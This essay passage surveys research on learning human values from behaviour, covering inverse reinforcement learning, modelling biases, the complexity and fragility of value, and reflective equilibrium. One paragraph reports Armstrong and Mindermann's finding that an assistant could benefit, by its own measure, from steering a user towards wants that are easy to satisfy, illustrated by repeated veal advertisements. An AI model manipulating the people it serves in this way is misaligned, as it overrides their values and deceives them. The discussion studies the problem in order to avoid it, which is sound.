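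One reader of Armstrong's post thought that ordinary examples would be enough to rule out harmful reward functions. That morning he had picked up a knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which seemed to rule out any reward function that favours stabbing. But the negative pair also predicts that he makes the sandwich, so the example counts against it only if we assume that people usually choose what they want. Armstrong accepted that a few such assumptions would eliminate the crudest pairs, but expected that many of the remaining pairs would still be simpler than the sensible one. Designers who excluded all of those would have defined the person's values by hand. The reader expected a large collection of everyday examples to leave few harmful reward functions, but neither of them tested his prediction.

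Another reader proposed requiring the person's behaviour to be much better than random at achieving R, but then noticed that this would tend to find simple side effects of what people do, such as increasing disorder in the universe. A further objection was that human actions might make a terrible future more likely, for reasons nobody understands yet. A system with this assumption could conclude that people want that future.

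Trades offer a more precise test. Suppose someone swaps one A and one E for a B, the B for a C, and the C for an A. He has the A he started with and has lost an E. If he then gives up an A for ten Es, he evidently cares about Es, so he may be neglecting small losses. The reader who suggested this test acknowledged that it assumes the trades have no value in themselves, but someone who enjoys bargaining might have got what he wanted.

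What a person says about herself is also useful evidence, but using it still requires an assumption. The woman may say that she would refuse the goose if she had more courage. Her policy already includes this remark, and the planner that ignores rewards reproduces it like everything else she does. To treat the remark as evidence of a lapse, the learner has to assume that such remarks are usually sincere and reasonably accurate.

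Knowing how a person makes decisions can help distinguish between accounts of her preferences that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing confidently. Alice calls. She might want to win the money or to seduce Bob by letting him win, and in this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above a half, she seems to want the money. If she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below a half, she seems to want Bob to win.

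This works only if the part of the procedure labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. Processes in the brain aren't labelled, so someone still has to decide which ones represent beliefs and which represent desires. Armstrong's use of partial preferences depends on such decisions.

An agent's values can remain unclear even when its program is fully known. Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outside observer presses a switch, and then keeps pressing a second button until the observer presses the switch again. Three accounts of its values fit the whole program. The agent may value the first button, in which case the switch overrides its wishes. It may value the second button and be free to act on this only after the observer intervenes. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys.

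The same ambiguity affects an AI system that can influence the person it serves. Suppose the woman starts ordering veal after an assistant has shown her hundreds of advertisements for it. She may have acquired a taste for veal, or the advertisements may have overridden values that haven't changed. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system that gave even a small probability to the first kind of explanation could gain by its own measure by steering people towards wants that are easy to satisfy. To tell the two kinds apart, it would need an assumption about which influences are legitimate, as well as a record of what people choose afterwards.

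### Assuming or learning the biases

A common approach is to model the person's mistakes. Boltzmann rationality, the simplest such model, treats mistakes as random, so a person who repeatedly makes the same mistake will seem to want the result. Other models include a bias, such as short-sighted planning or giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and estimate its strength together with the person's preferences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes other models, from cognitive science, that represent people as planners who may act on false beliefs. If the woman eats a cheese made with calf rennet because she thinks it is vegetarian, such a model can explain her choice without attributing to her a taste for calf rennet.

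A known bias can even make a person's values easier to infer. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites 2021 work by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which modelling structured irrationality made reward inference better than it could be from perfectly rational behaviour. A person's predictable mistakes may reveal which options she finds nearly as good as the best one. If she always picked the best, her choices would reveal nothing about how she ranks the others.

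In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases instead of specifying them. They used a planner with many adjustable parameters so it could represent kinds of irrationality nobody had listed in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann, who cite an early version of the work, call it a promising first try and describe its two assumptions. One is that the person is close to noisily rational, so the planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to fit systematic mistakes. The other is that the planner can learn from examples in which the reward is already known.

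Either assumption makes the degenerate pairs much harder to reach. A planner that ignores rewards is far from noisy rationality, and it would fail on examples where different known rewards lead to different behaviour. But the first assumption could also prevent the method from finding a severe bias. The second needs situations where somebody already knows what a person wants, such as a game with a stated score, and assumes that her biases there resemble her biases elsewhere. If the woman tends to give in to her parents, that bias may not show up when she plays chess.

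Later work has adjusted how rational the model assumes people to be, based on their expertise or the kind of feedback they give. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* objects to making one adjustment for a whole scenario. If a question tends to mislead people, giving less weight to every answer also discounts the answers of those who weren't misled. The paper proposes basing the adjustment on the particular response instead.

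### What recent work can and cannot identify

Much of the recent research assumes a planner, or a limited class of planners, and asks how much of the reward function behaviour then reveals. Even a fully known planner leaves some ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes this ambiguity by listing the changes to a reward function that leave the resulting policy the same. One standard change, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, is to replace r(s, a) with

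r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ·E[Φ(s′)],

where s is the current state, s′ is the next one, γ discounts future rewards and Φ assigns any number to each state. The amount deducted for moving to a state cancels, on average, the amount added once the person is there. These changes don't affect what is best in the setting where the data come from, and no quantity of data will reveal them.

If the assumed planner is wrong, the errors can be more serious. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward function becomes faulty. These conditions show which departures are harmless, but applying them requires knowing how the person departs from the model, which cannot be inferred from behaviour without a further assumption.

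In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still finding out what they like. They first assume only that the person's average loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which action is best but not, in general, how much the person values the others. Someone who orders the same dish every night may love it and hate everything else on the menu, or may like every dish equally.

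The result is very different if the person becomes Boltzmann-rational. The observer can then read the difference in reward between two options from how often she picks each:

R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) · ln(frequency of a / frequency of b).

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error tends to zero if the person's estimates of her rewards improve quickly enough and she keeps trying every option. But the observer has to know β, and those estimates have to approach her true rewards. If a lasting bias kept them from doing so, the calculation would recover what she mistakenly believes she likes.

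Other researchers use weaker or different assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires only a declared limit on how far each person falls short of the best behaviour, and finds every reward function consistent with those limits. An assistant could then look for a decision acceptable under all of them. This is possible because the declared limits exclude most reward functions. Without them, the set would again contain every reward function, and the bound on regret would apply in full.

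*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) compares several people's choices to separate what they value from irrelevant influences. Its guarantee requires that every genuine factor influences everyone and that no irrelevant factor influences everyone. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply if all raters prefer longer answers for no good reason, or if only some people hold a genuine value, such as wanting answers to respect their religion. The theorem states precisely when the method works, but its conditions already assume a view about what counts as a value.

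Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an observer can detect a bias. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. A biased user misperceives some of the results. Suppose two restaurants serve a good meal 80 and 50 per cent of the time, but a biased user fails to notice half of the good meals. Her choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose restaurants serve a good meal 40 and 25 per cent of the time. In simulations, several methods of classifying users from their choices were right 50 per cent of the time, the same as guessing.

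Confirmation bias, in which the user discounts bad results from an option she already thinks is good, is easier to detect. In one simulation, a user with this bias had lost 17 times as much as an unbiased one after 1,000 choices. But an observer can expose the bias by making the favoured option fail repeatedly, because a biased user will keep choosing it when an unbiased user would abandon it. Biechy and colleagues could separate the two types with high reliability after 16 rounds of forced choices and failures, or after 27 rounds if the user chose freely. Similar tests can fail for the first kind of bias, because a user who overlooks good meals will not misperceive forced failures.

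All the users in these tests were simulated, and the researchers warn that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice. They would prohibit fabricated outcomes and test people only with their consent, in settings where little is at stake. The tests work by revealing more of the user's policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner already knows. The tests can distinguish between users who would react differently, but not between two explanations of the same reactions. A woman who goes back to a restaurant after 16 bad meals may be ignoring the evidence about the food, or going because her brother is the cook.

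## Whether human values are simple, and whether simpler values are better

A learner that could tell which of a person's choices were mistakes would know whether the woman's three family meals were lapses, and it could discard the degenerate pairs. It would still have to choose among descriptions of her values that fit everything she had said so far. Choosing the shortest would make sense if human values tended to be simple, or if simpler values were better. Many people who write about AI alignment deny that human values tend to be simple. Whether simpler values are better is harder to settle, partly because some people want their values to be simple and others don't.

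### How much there is to describe

The thesis that human values are complex comes mainly from Yudkowsky. Under this thesis, the things people care about have high Kolmogorov complexity, so no short program describes them. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, applies the thesis to an AI system that can learn nothing more from people once its designers have finished it. Such a system would need goals containing a large amount of information to do acceptably well. Short procedures, such as asking people what they want, are compatible with the thesis because most of the information then comes from the answers. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011) recommends that a system learn human values in detail and use them as the basis for further reflection.

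Arguments for the thesis often begin with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures and people seem to value for their own sake. The list, which Yudkowsky cites from Frankena's 1973 book *Ethics*, includes health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, fairness, adventure, self-expression and a good reputation. It ends with "etc.", and the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong notes that it may leave out a great many values.

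A long list could still have a short explanation, just as one general preference explained 37 of the woman's verdicts. For example, people might want freedom only because it makes them happy. To test this, Arbital considers what a powerful system would do if it cared only about happiness. More freedom often makes people happier, so a system with limited power might provide it. With enough power, the system would find a more effective way to produce happiness, such as keeping a huge number of brains at maximum happiness with no freedom. Anyone who objects to this outcome wants freedom for some reason besides happiness.

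We can test in the same way whether the woman values family meals only because they please her parents. If she does, an ordinary assistant would help her get to dinner on time, but a much more capable one could send a convincing double in her place, or give her parents a drug that made every evening as pleasant as Christmas. If she would refuse both, she wants something from the meals besides her parents' pleasure. Her reactions to such strange cases may be unreliable, as Steiner warned about unfamiliar questions in general. But familiar cases can't test this, because in everyday life eating with her parents and pleasing them go together.

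Each item on Frankena's list may also need a long definition. Arbital describes a designer who tries to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI system. The system first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a perfect simulation. The designer then has to explain why relationships should be with real people, and which relationships are good. Each answer adds information that the earlier answers did not imply.

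Arbital also gives a general reason to expect attempts to compress values to fail. Most strings, like records of coin tosses, have no short description. This argument is not decisive, because human values are the product of a historical process rather than a random string, and a simple process can produce something that looks complicated.

Readers of Yudkowsky's essays disagreed about what this history implies. One compared human values to the 8,000 parts of the function that the chess computer Deep Blue used to evaluate positions. If somebody lost them all, they could work out replacements from the aim of winning at chess. Similarly, evolution gave people affection and curiosity because these helped their ancestors reproduce. Another reader answered that if Deep Blue had loved the 8,000 parts for their own sake, winning would have been no substitute. People seem to be in that position. A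 couple who use contraception still want affection, although it no longer serves the purpose it evolved for.

A very short program might produce human values by re-running evolution until a species like ours appeared. Arbital considers a program that creates and discards a hundred billion intelligent species on the way, and excludes such programs because they would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and because the treatment of those species would be unacceptable.

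The thesis that human values are complex is compatible with the simplicity prior, under which shorter descriptions start out more probable, because there are far more long descriptions than short ones. Any one 20-bit description is 2⁸⁰ times as probable as any one 100-bit description, but there can be about 2⁸⁰ times as many 100-bit descriptions. The prior therefore helps us choose between two given descriptions but gives us little reason to expect the right one to be short.

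Someone can therefore accept the thesis and still look for the shortest description that fits, but a small amount of evidence justifies only a short description. The woman's family preference took 12 bits to state and was not worth adding until the third family meal. Arbital raises the same concern about a 1,000-byte specification when the evidence leaves 50 bytes undetermined. With limited evidence, the criterion tends to leave out values a person has and rarely adds intricate ones she lacks.

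### When one missing part ruins the rest

Arbital uses "fragility of value" for the separate claim that a small omission can be ruinous, so that a system with 950 of the 1,000 bytes might achieve none of the possible value instead of 95 per cent. LessWrong compares this to dialling a friend's phone number with nine of the ten digits correct, which doesn't reach somebody who is 90 per cent like the friend.

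In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition. It might replay one excellent experience forever. Another might want the feelings that people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything, and so feel that it had helped a friend when it had helped nobody. A third might make real discoveries but have no conscious experience, so nobody would enjoy them. Yudkowsky is unsure whether the third is possible. He claims that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be.

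Values can be complex without being fragile. Suppose someone cares about ten goods, and a system divides one unit of resources among them. If the value of the result is the sum of the square roots of the ten shares, the best division gives a tenth to each and scores 3.16. A system that omits one good will divide everything equally among the other nine and score 3, about 95 per cent of the maximum. If the value is instead the product of the ten shares, the same omission gives zero. The list of goods is equally long in both cases, so the difference comes from how the goods combine. A short description can also be fragile, since deleting "conscious" from "conscious happiness" could be disastrous.

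If values are fragile, it matters much more that short descriptions tend to leave things out. Everyone the woman has ever eaten with was conscious, so a clause requiring her companions to be conscious would not make the description fit her verdicts any better, and the shortest description omits it. An assistant that only orders dinner will never need the clause, but a system that could design her companions would.

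Some readers doubted that boredom was a good example, because new information is useful for almost any goal, so a system might seek variety even if nobody had included it among its values. Yudkowsky replies in his essay that exploration eventually stops being useful. A diner who wanted only the best dinners might try each of 30 dishes five times and then order the winner every night for the rest of her life, but most people want something new now and then for its own sake.

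Yudkowsky, in *In Praise of Boredom*, identifies sympathy, boredom and consciousness as components of human values whose loss would destroy most of the future's value. He adds that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had independently evolved only these three. This suggests that a small part of a description of human values may matter far more than the rest, although none of the three has an obvious short definition.

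### Whether people would keep the complexity

In 2011 Wei Dai questioned whether we can learn much about human values from evolution's influence on human drives. If people's actual values are those they would endorse after enough reflection, many of their drives may be mere behaviour that they would then discard. A full description of someone's behaviour would include a tendency to curse at random because of Tourette syndrome, or exactly how easily they get addicted to gambling, but neither has to be among their values. Another possibility raised on LessWrong is that only some human values matter morally, and that these form a manageable subset.

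One reader asked Dai whether he would really discard boredom or sympathy. He thought he might, and said he sometimes wished he got bored less easily. He traced his dislike of the idea of people enjoying the same thing over and over to a dislike of things that are too easy, and then to a wish to show that he likes a challenge. He did not want to base his values on that. He thought we need reasons to turn an intuition into a preference, but not to leave it out.

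This choice of starting point has a large effect on which values people keep. If every intuition needs a supporting reason, the woman might stop lighting a candle on her late father's birthday, because she may have no reason for it except that it matters to her. If she instead needs a reason to stop, she will probably continue. The same reader concluded that reflection could lead people to very different values. Whether someone's values stay complex may depend on whether she begins by strengthening or weakening her safeguards against simplification.

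Another reader argued that we should expect human values to be complex by default. Few of the possible sets of values are simple, and a brain contains a great deal of information, so we would need strong evidence that a person's values are among those few. A reply pointed out that much of mathematics is simple, so it is less obvious that simplicity is rare. Neither argument helps much with a particular person. It would be better to see which attitudes she keeps after thinking about them.

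Some attitudes are likely to survive reflection because the people who hold them don't want to lose them. A mother who loves her children has a strong reason to avoid any reflection that would end with her not loving them. One commenter thought this would preserve much of the complexity of human values, but another objected that many beliefs also make people want to protect them, which is no reason to hold them. Reflection may also simplify what we approve of without simplifying what we enjoy. A person might reduce her moral views to a few principles while her enjoyment of a meal still depends on its salt and texture, the weather and what she ate yesterday.

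One critic saw little point in debating whether human values are simple while nobody can settle the question. Even if they are simple, the critic argued, our present knowledge of them is not, and we can give a system only what we know. Dai replied that the debate affects which plans are worth trying. Designers can rule out writing human values into an AI system by hand if the right description of them is complex, but if it is simple, somebody might find it within a few decades and write it in directly. In a comment on Arbital's entry, another reader argued that even if everybody were certain they wanted only as much diamond as possible, we would still not be ready to commit irrevocably to one exact specification.

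### Two people and one theory of population

Dai's argument applies best to people who already expect to endorse a simple moral theory, such as total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their total welfare. It ranks two trillion people with a welfare of 1 each (two trillion in total) above ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each (one trillion in total), although every life in the larger population is barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion.

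Suppose two people give the same 30 verdicts about imaginary populations. Twenty-eight agree with total utilitarianism, and two reject versions of the repugnant conclusion. The first person wants to be a total utilitarian and sees her two objections as a failure of nerve. She is like the people Armstrong described, who would not settle for 99.99 per cent of the theory. The second person thinks his two objections count against the theory.

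Description length can't tell these people apart. If total utilitarianism takes 15 bits to state, the theory with its exceptions takes

15 + log₂ 31 + log₂ C(30, 2) ≈ 28.7 bits,

which is slightly less than the 30 bits for a list. The calculation is the same for both people because their verdicts are the same. They differ in a meta-preference, since she wants the theory to override the verdicts and he wants the verdicts to override the theory.

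The second person might look for a better theory, such as one that subtracts 5 from everyone's welfare before adding. Each of the two trillion people then contributes −4, so their population ranks far below the happy one. But adding 100 people with a welfare of 4, whose lives are worth living, lowers the total by 100. Adding one miserable person with a welfare of −50 lowers it by only 55, so the new theory ranks adding the miserable person above adding the other 100. He could add another clause to prevent this and then check what that clause implies.

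Difficulties like this lead some people back to the simple theory. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong mentions a paper which he reads as arguing that only total utilitarianism avoids a series of counterintuitive problems. He disagrees that they are problems, but recognises that other people have very different intuitions. He also suggests that we could define philosophers as people who highly value consistency, simplicity and logic. A simpler result may match what such people want better, but for others it may just be a loss.

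Even the first person's theory is longer than it looks, because if she wants exactly total utilitarianism, she still has to decide what that is. A reader of Dai's argument listed some of the questions a utilitarian has to answer. Do two exact copies of a mind count twice? Can a program have ten times as much pleasure because it stores a bigger number? How should we compare infinite populations? Different answers lead to very different recommendations, and the reader thought utilitarians had made little progress on such questions in 60 years. Dai replied that few utilitarians had a reason to be so precise until recently.

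### What could correct a theory that is too simple

Scientists can start with a simple theory without deciding in advance how simple the truth is, because later observations may correct the theory. Newton's theory of gravity was very successful, but in the nineteenth century astronomers found that Mercury's orbit turns faster than the theory predicts, by about 43 seconds of arc per century. Einstein's general relativity accounted for the difference in 1915.

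The philosopher John Norton, in a commentary published by the University of Pittsburgh (2012), objects to Thomas Kuhn's description of simplicity, accuracy and consistency as "values" that scientists hold. Norton thinks Kuhn should have called them criteria and explained how they guide us towards the truth. An inconsistent theory, for example, can't be true. Kuhn's word "values" may be more accurate when we describe a person's preferences. Where her preferences are unsettled, there is no existing truth for a simple description to indicate, and simplicity matters only if she or somebody else wants it.

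Arbital contrasts learning about facts with learning about values. Good reasoning about facts has a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simple and match the evidence. Natural selection favoured people who could find fruit and notice plots against them, and the same abilities later let people discover general relativity. If values have no such core, a system that handles three kinds of moral problem correctly may fail on a fourth. One reader of Dai's argument went further and claimed that the usual arguments for Occam's razor apply to facts but not to values. The reader thought that someone who understood this might stop expecting her own values to be simple.

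A person's new verdicts are the closest equivalent to new observations in science. If the woman declines the veal at her brother's wedding, this counts against the description with two general preferences. But a system that acts on a mistaken description can change the person who would have corrected it, whereas a physicist's mistake about Mercury doesn't change its orbit. *Value is Fragile* describes the extreme case, in which a system destroys every mind that holds a certain value and nobody is left who wants to restore it.

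Reflection can test a description on cases that have not come up. The woman can consider what her rule about animal suffering implies for foxes and decide whether she accepts it. But she risks changing her verdict only because the rule requires it. An astronomer who altered the recorded position of Mercury to match Newton's theory would have learned nothing about gravity. A comment on *complexity based moral values* describes the same risk for beliefs in general. Correct beliefs are consistent, but if we force our beliefs to be consistent, we may change a correct one to fit a mistaken one.

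The woman could also read the description and say whether she accepts it. Her answer means more if she has seen what the description implies, since "avoid what makes animals suffer" is easy to accept before considering what it implies about foxes. If she knows the consequences and still accepts the description a year later, we have little basis for calling it too simple. Unlike an observation of Mercury, however, her acceptance may help make the description true, so it matters how the system presented it to her.

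### Scoring a theory against a person's commitments

Reflective equilibrium is a philosophical method for bringing a person's principles and judgments into agreement. As Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) describe it in *Reflective equilibrium*, she starts with her commitments on a subject and tries to systematise them under a few principles. Where the commitments and principles conflict, she adjusts one or the other until they fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* adds that her initial judgments can be general as well as particular. They count as judgments because she actually holds them, whereas a principle is a proposed representation of her outlook.

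Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned this into a model that a computer can run. It gives each combination of a theory and a set of commitments the score

Z = α_A·A + α_S·S + α_F·F,

where A measures how well the theory accounts for the commitments, S measures how systematic the theory is, and F measures how faithful the commitments are to those the person started with. The three weights α add up to 1. Each of A, S and F equals 1 − x², with a different x for each.

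| Measure | How to calculate x |
|---|---|
| Account (A) | Add 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication the person has not accepted. Divide by the number of questions. |
| Systematicity (S) | Subtract 1 from the number of principles. Divide by the number of sentences the theory contains or implies. |
| Faithfulness (F) | Count the original commitments that the person has dropped or reversed. Divide by the number of questions. |

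Because x is squared, one small misfit costs very little, and each additional one costs more.

Beisbart and colleagues illustrate the model with seven abstract sentences, which we can make concrete. The woman's cousin is considering two principles. The first is that something is fine to eat or wear exactly when no animal suffered for it. It implies refusing fur, the Christmas goose and the Easter lamb, and accepting her mother's lentil soup, but it leaves open whether to join in the carols. The second is to do what the family does at family gatherings. It implies eating the goose, the lamb and the soup and joining in the carols, but it leaves open whether to buy fur. The cousin starts out refusing fur and the goose, eating the lamb and the soup, and singing. Neither principle fits all five commitments, and the two contradict each other.

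The researchers set the weights at 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness. In the run they describe, the cousin would go through four changes.

| Change | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| She adopts the family principle, with refusing fur as a second principle | 0.970 |
| She brings her commitments into line with this theory, and so agrees to eat the goose | 0.987 |
| She removes fur from the theory | 0.991 |
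| She gives up her objection to fur | 0.992 |

Although the family principle does not conflict with refusing fur, the cousin gives up her objection to fur because it is unconnected to her other remaining commitments, and keeping it would make her theory less systematic or leave something unexplained. The woman's candle could disappear for the same reason. The principle about animals leads to an equally good final score, but then the cousin refuses the lamb and gives up her commitment to the carols. The program picks at random between changes that score equally well.

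The result changes if we raise the weight on faithfulness slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and lower the weight on systematicity by the same amount. In the highest-scoring combinations, the cousin then keeps either her objection to fur or her refusal of the goose, even though her theory does not support it.

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always ends and that no step lowers the score. When they ran it from 500 random starting points, it reached the highest possible score in 95 per cent of runs, and in 75 per cent of those the theory and the commitments matched exactly. In another 500 runs with random weights, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent. But the researchers chose a score that rewards systematicity, so the simulations don't show whether people should want more systematic values.

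They leave open how to set the weights. The method might require particular weights, the weights might depend on the subject, or each person might choose her own. If each person chooses, the importance of simplicity becomes one of her meta-preferences. The cousin could then keep her objection to fur. But Beisbart and colleagues note that the method would also give less specific advice and could seem arbitrary.

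The model measures simplicity crudely. A theory with a single principle gets full marks for systematicity, however complicated the principle is and even if it implies nothing except itself. Beisbart and colleagues suggest leaving complicated principles out of the set of sentences, but then someone has to judge beforehand which principles are too complicated. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the model and three variants, and examined other measures of systematicity because of shortcomings in the original. The results depended so heavily on the weights and the number of sentences that Freivogel and Cacean could draw no general conclusion about which variant performs best.

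People who use the method may also end up with different values. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a model in which every individual is certain to reach an equilibrium, but it was still surprisingly hard for a community to converge on a small number of them. If several people each find a tidy theory of their own values, the theories may have little in common.

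### Several principles or one

The philosopher W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that some moral principles have no deeper principle behind them. He listed duties such as keeping promises, making up for wrongs, showing gratitude, helping others and not harming them. In one of his examples, keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else, with all other consequences equal. If the only principle is to do the most good, we ought to break the promise. Ross did not think this was obvious, and he concluded that a promise has moral weight of its own. He thought it was more important for a theory to fit our moral convictions than to be simple.

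A list like Ross's is short, but it has no rule for resolving conflicts between duties. Ross left this to judgement in each case. A complete description of someone who thinks as he did would have to include that judgement, which could take far more bits than the duties. Clifford and colleagues found the same gap in constitutions for language models. A method that counts only principles would make Ross's view look much simpler than it is.

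Judgement may not always give an answer either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing values by several separate scores, or by an ordering that leaves some pairs of options unranked. If one option scores 9 for honesty and 2 for loyalty and another scores 5 for both, neither is better on both counts, and the description can leave them unranked. A single utility function would rank them, but only by assuming a trade-off rate between honesty and loyalty that the person may not have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore learn reward functions only for narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale.

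A defender of a single principle can reply that the intuition about promises is noise. In real life, broken promises damage trust, and our reaction may not adjust when an example stipulates that all other consequences are equal. If so, a simple theory should override the reaction. How many intuitions it should override depends on how much error we expect in them, as with the woman's family meals.

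We can check part of this reply, because random errors vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose someone considers ten differently worded versions of the promise case and sides with the promise in at least nine. If she were answering at random, this would happen only about 1 per cent of the time. Her steady intuition could still be a bias, but to show this we would need evidence besides its conflict with the theory, such as a false belief behind it or her own wish to be rid of it. Otherwise, we would be using the theory to dismiss the evidence against it. The total utilitarian who is ashamed of her two objections provides such evidence, unlike the person who gave the same 30 verdicts and stands by his objections.
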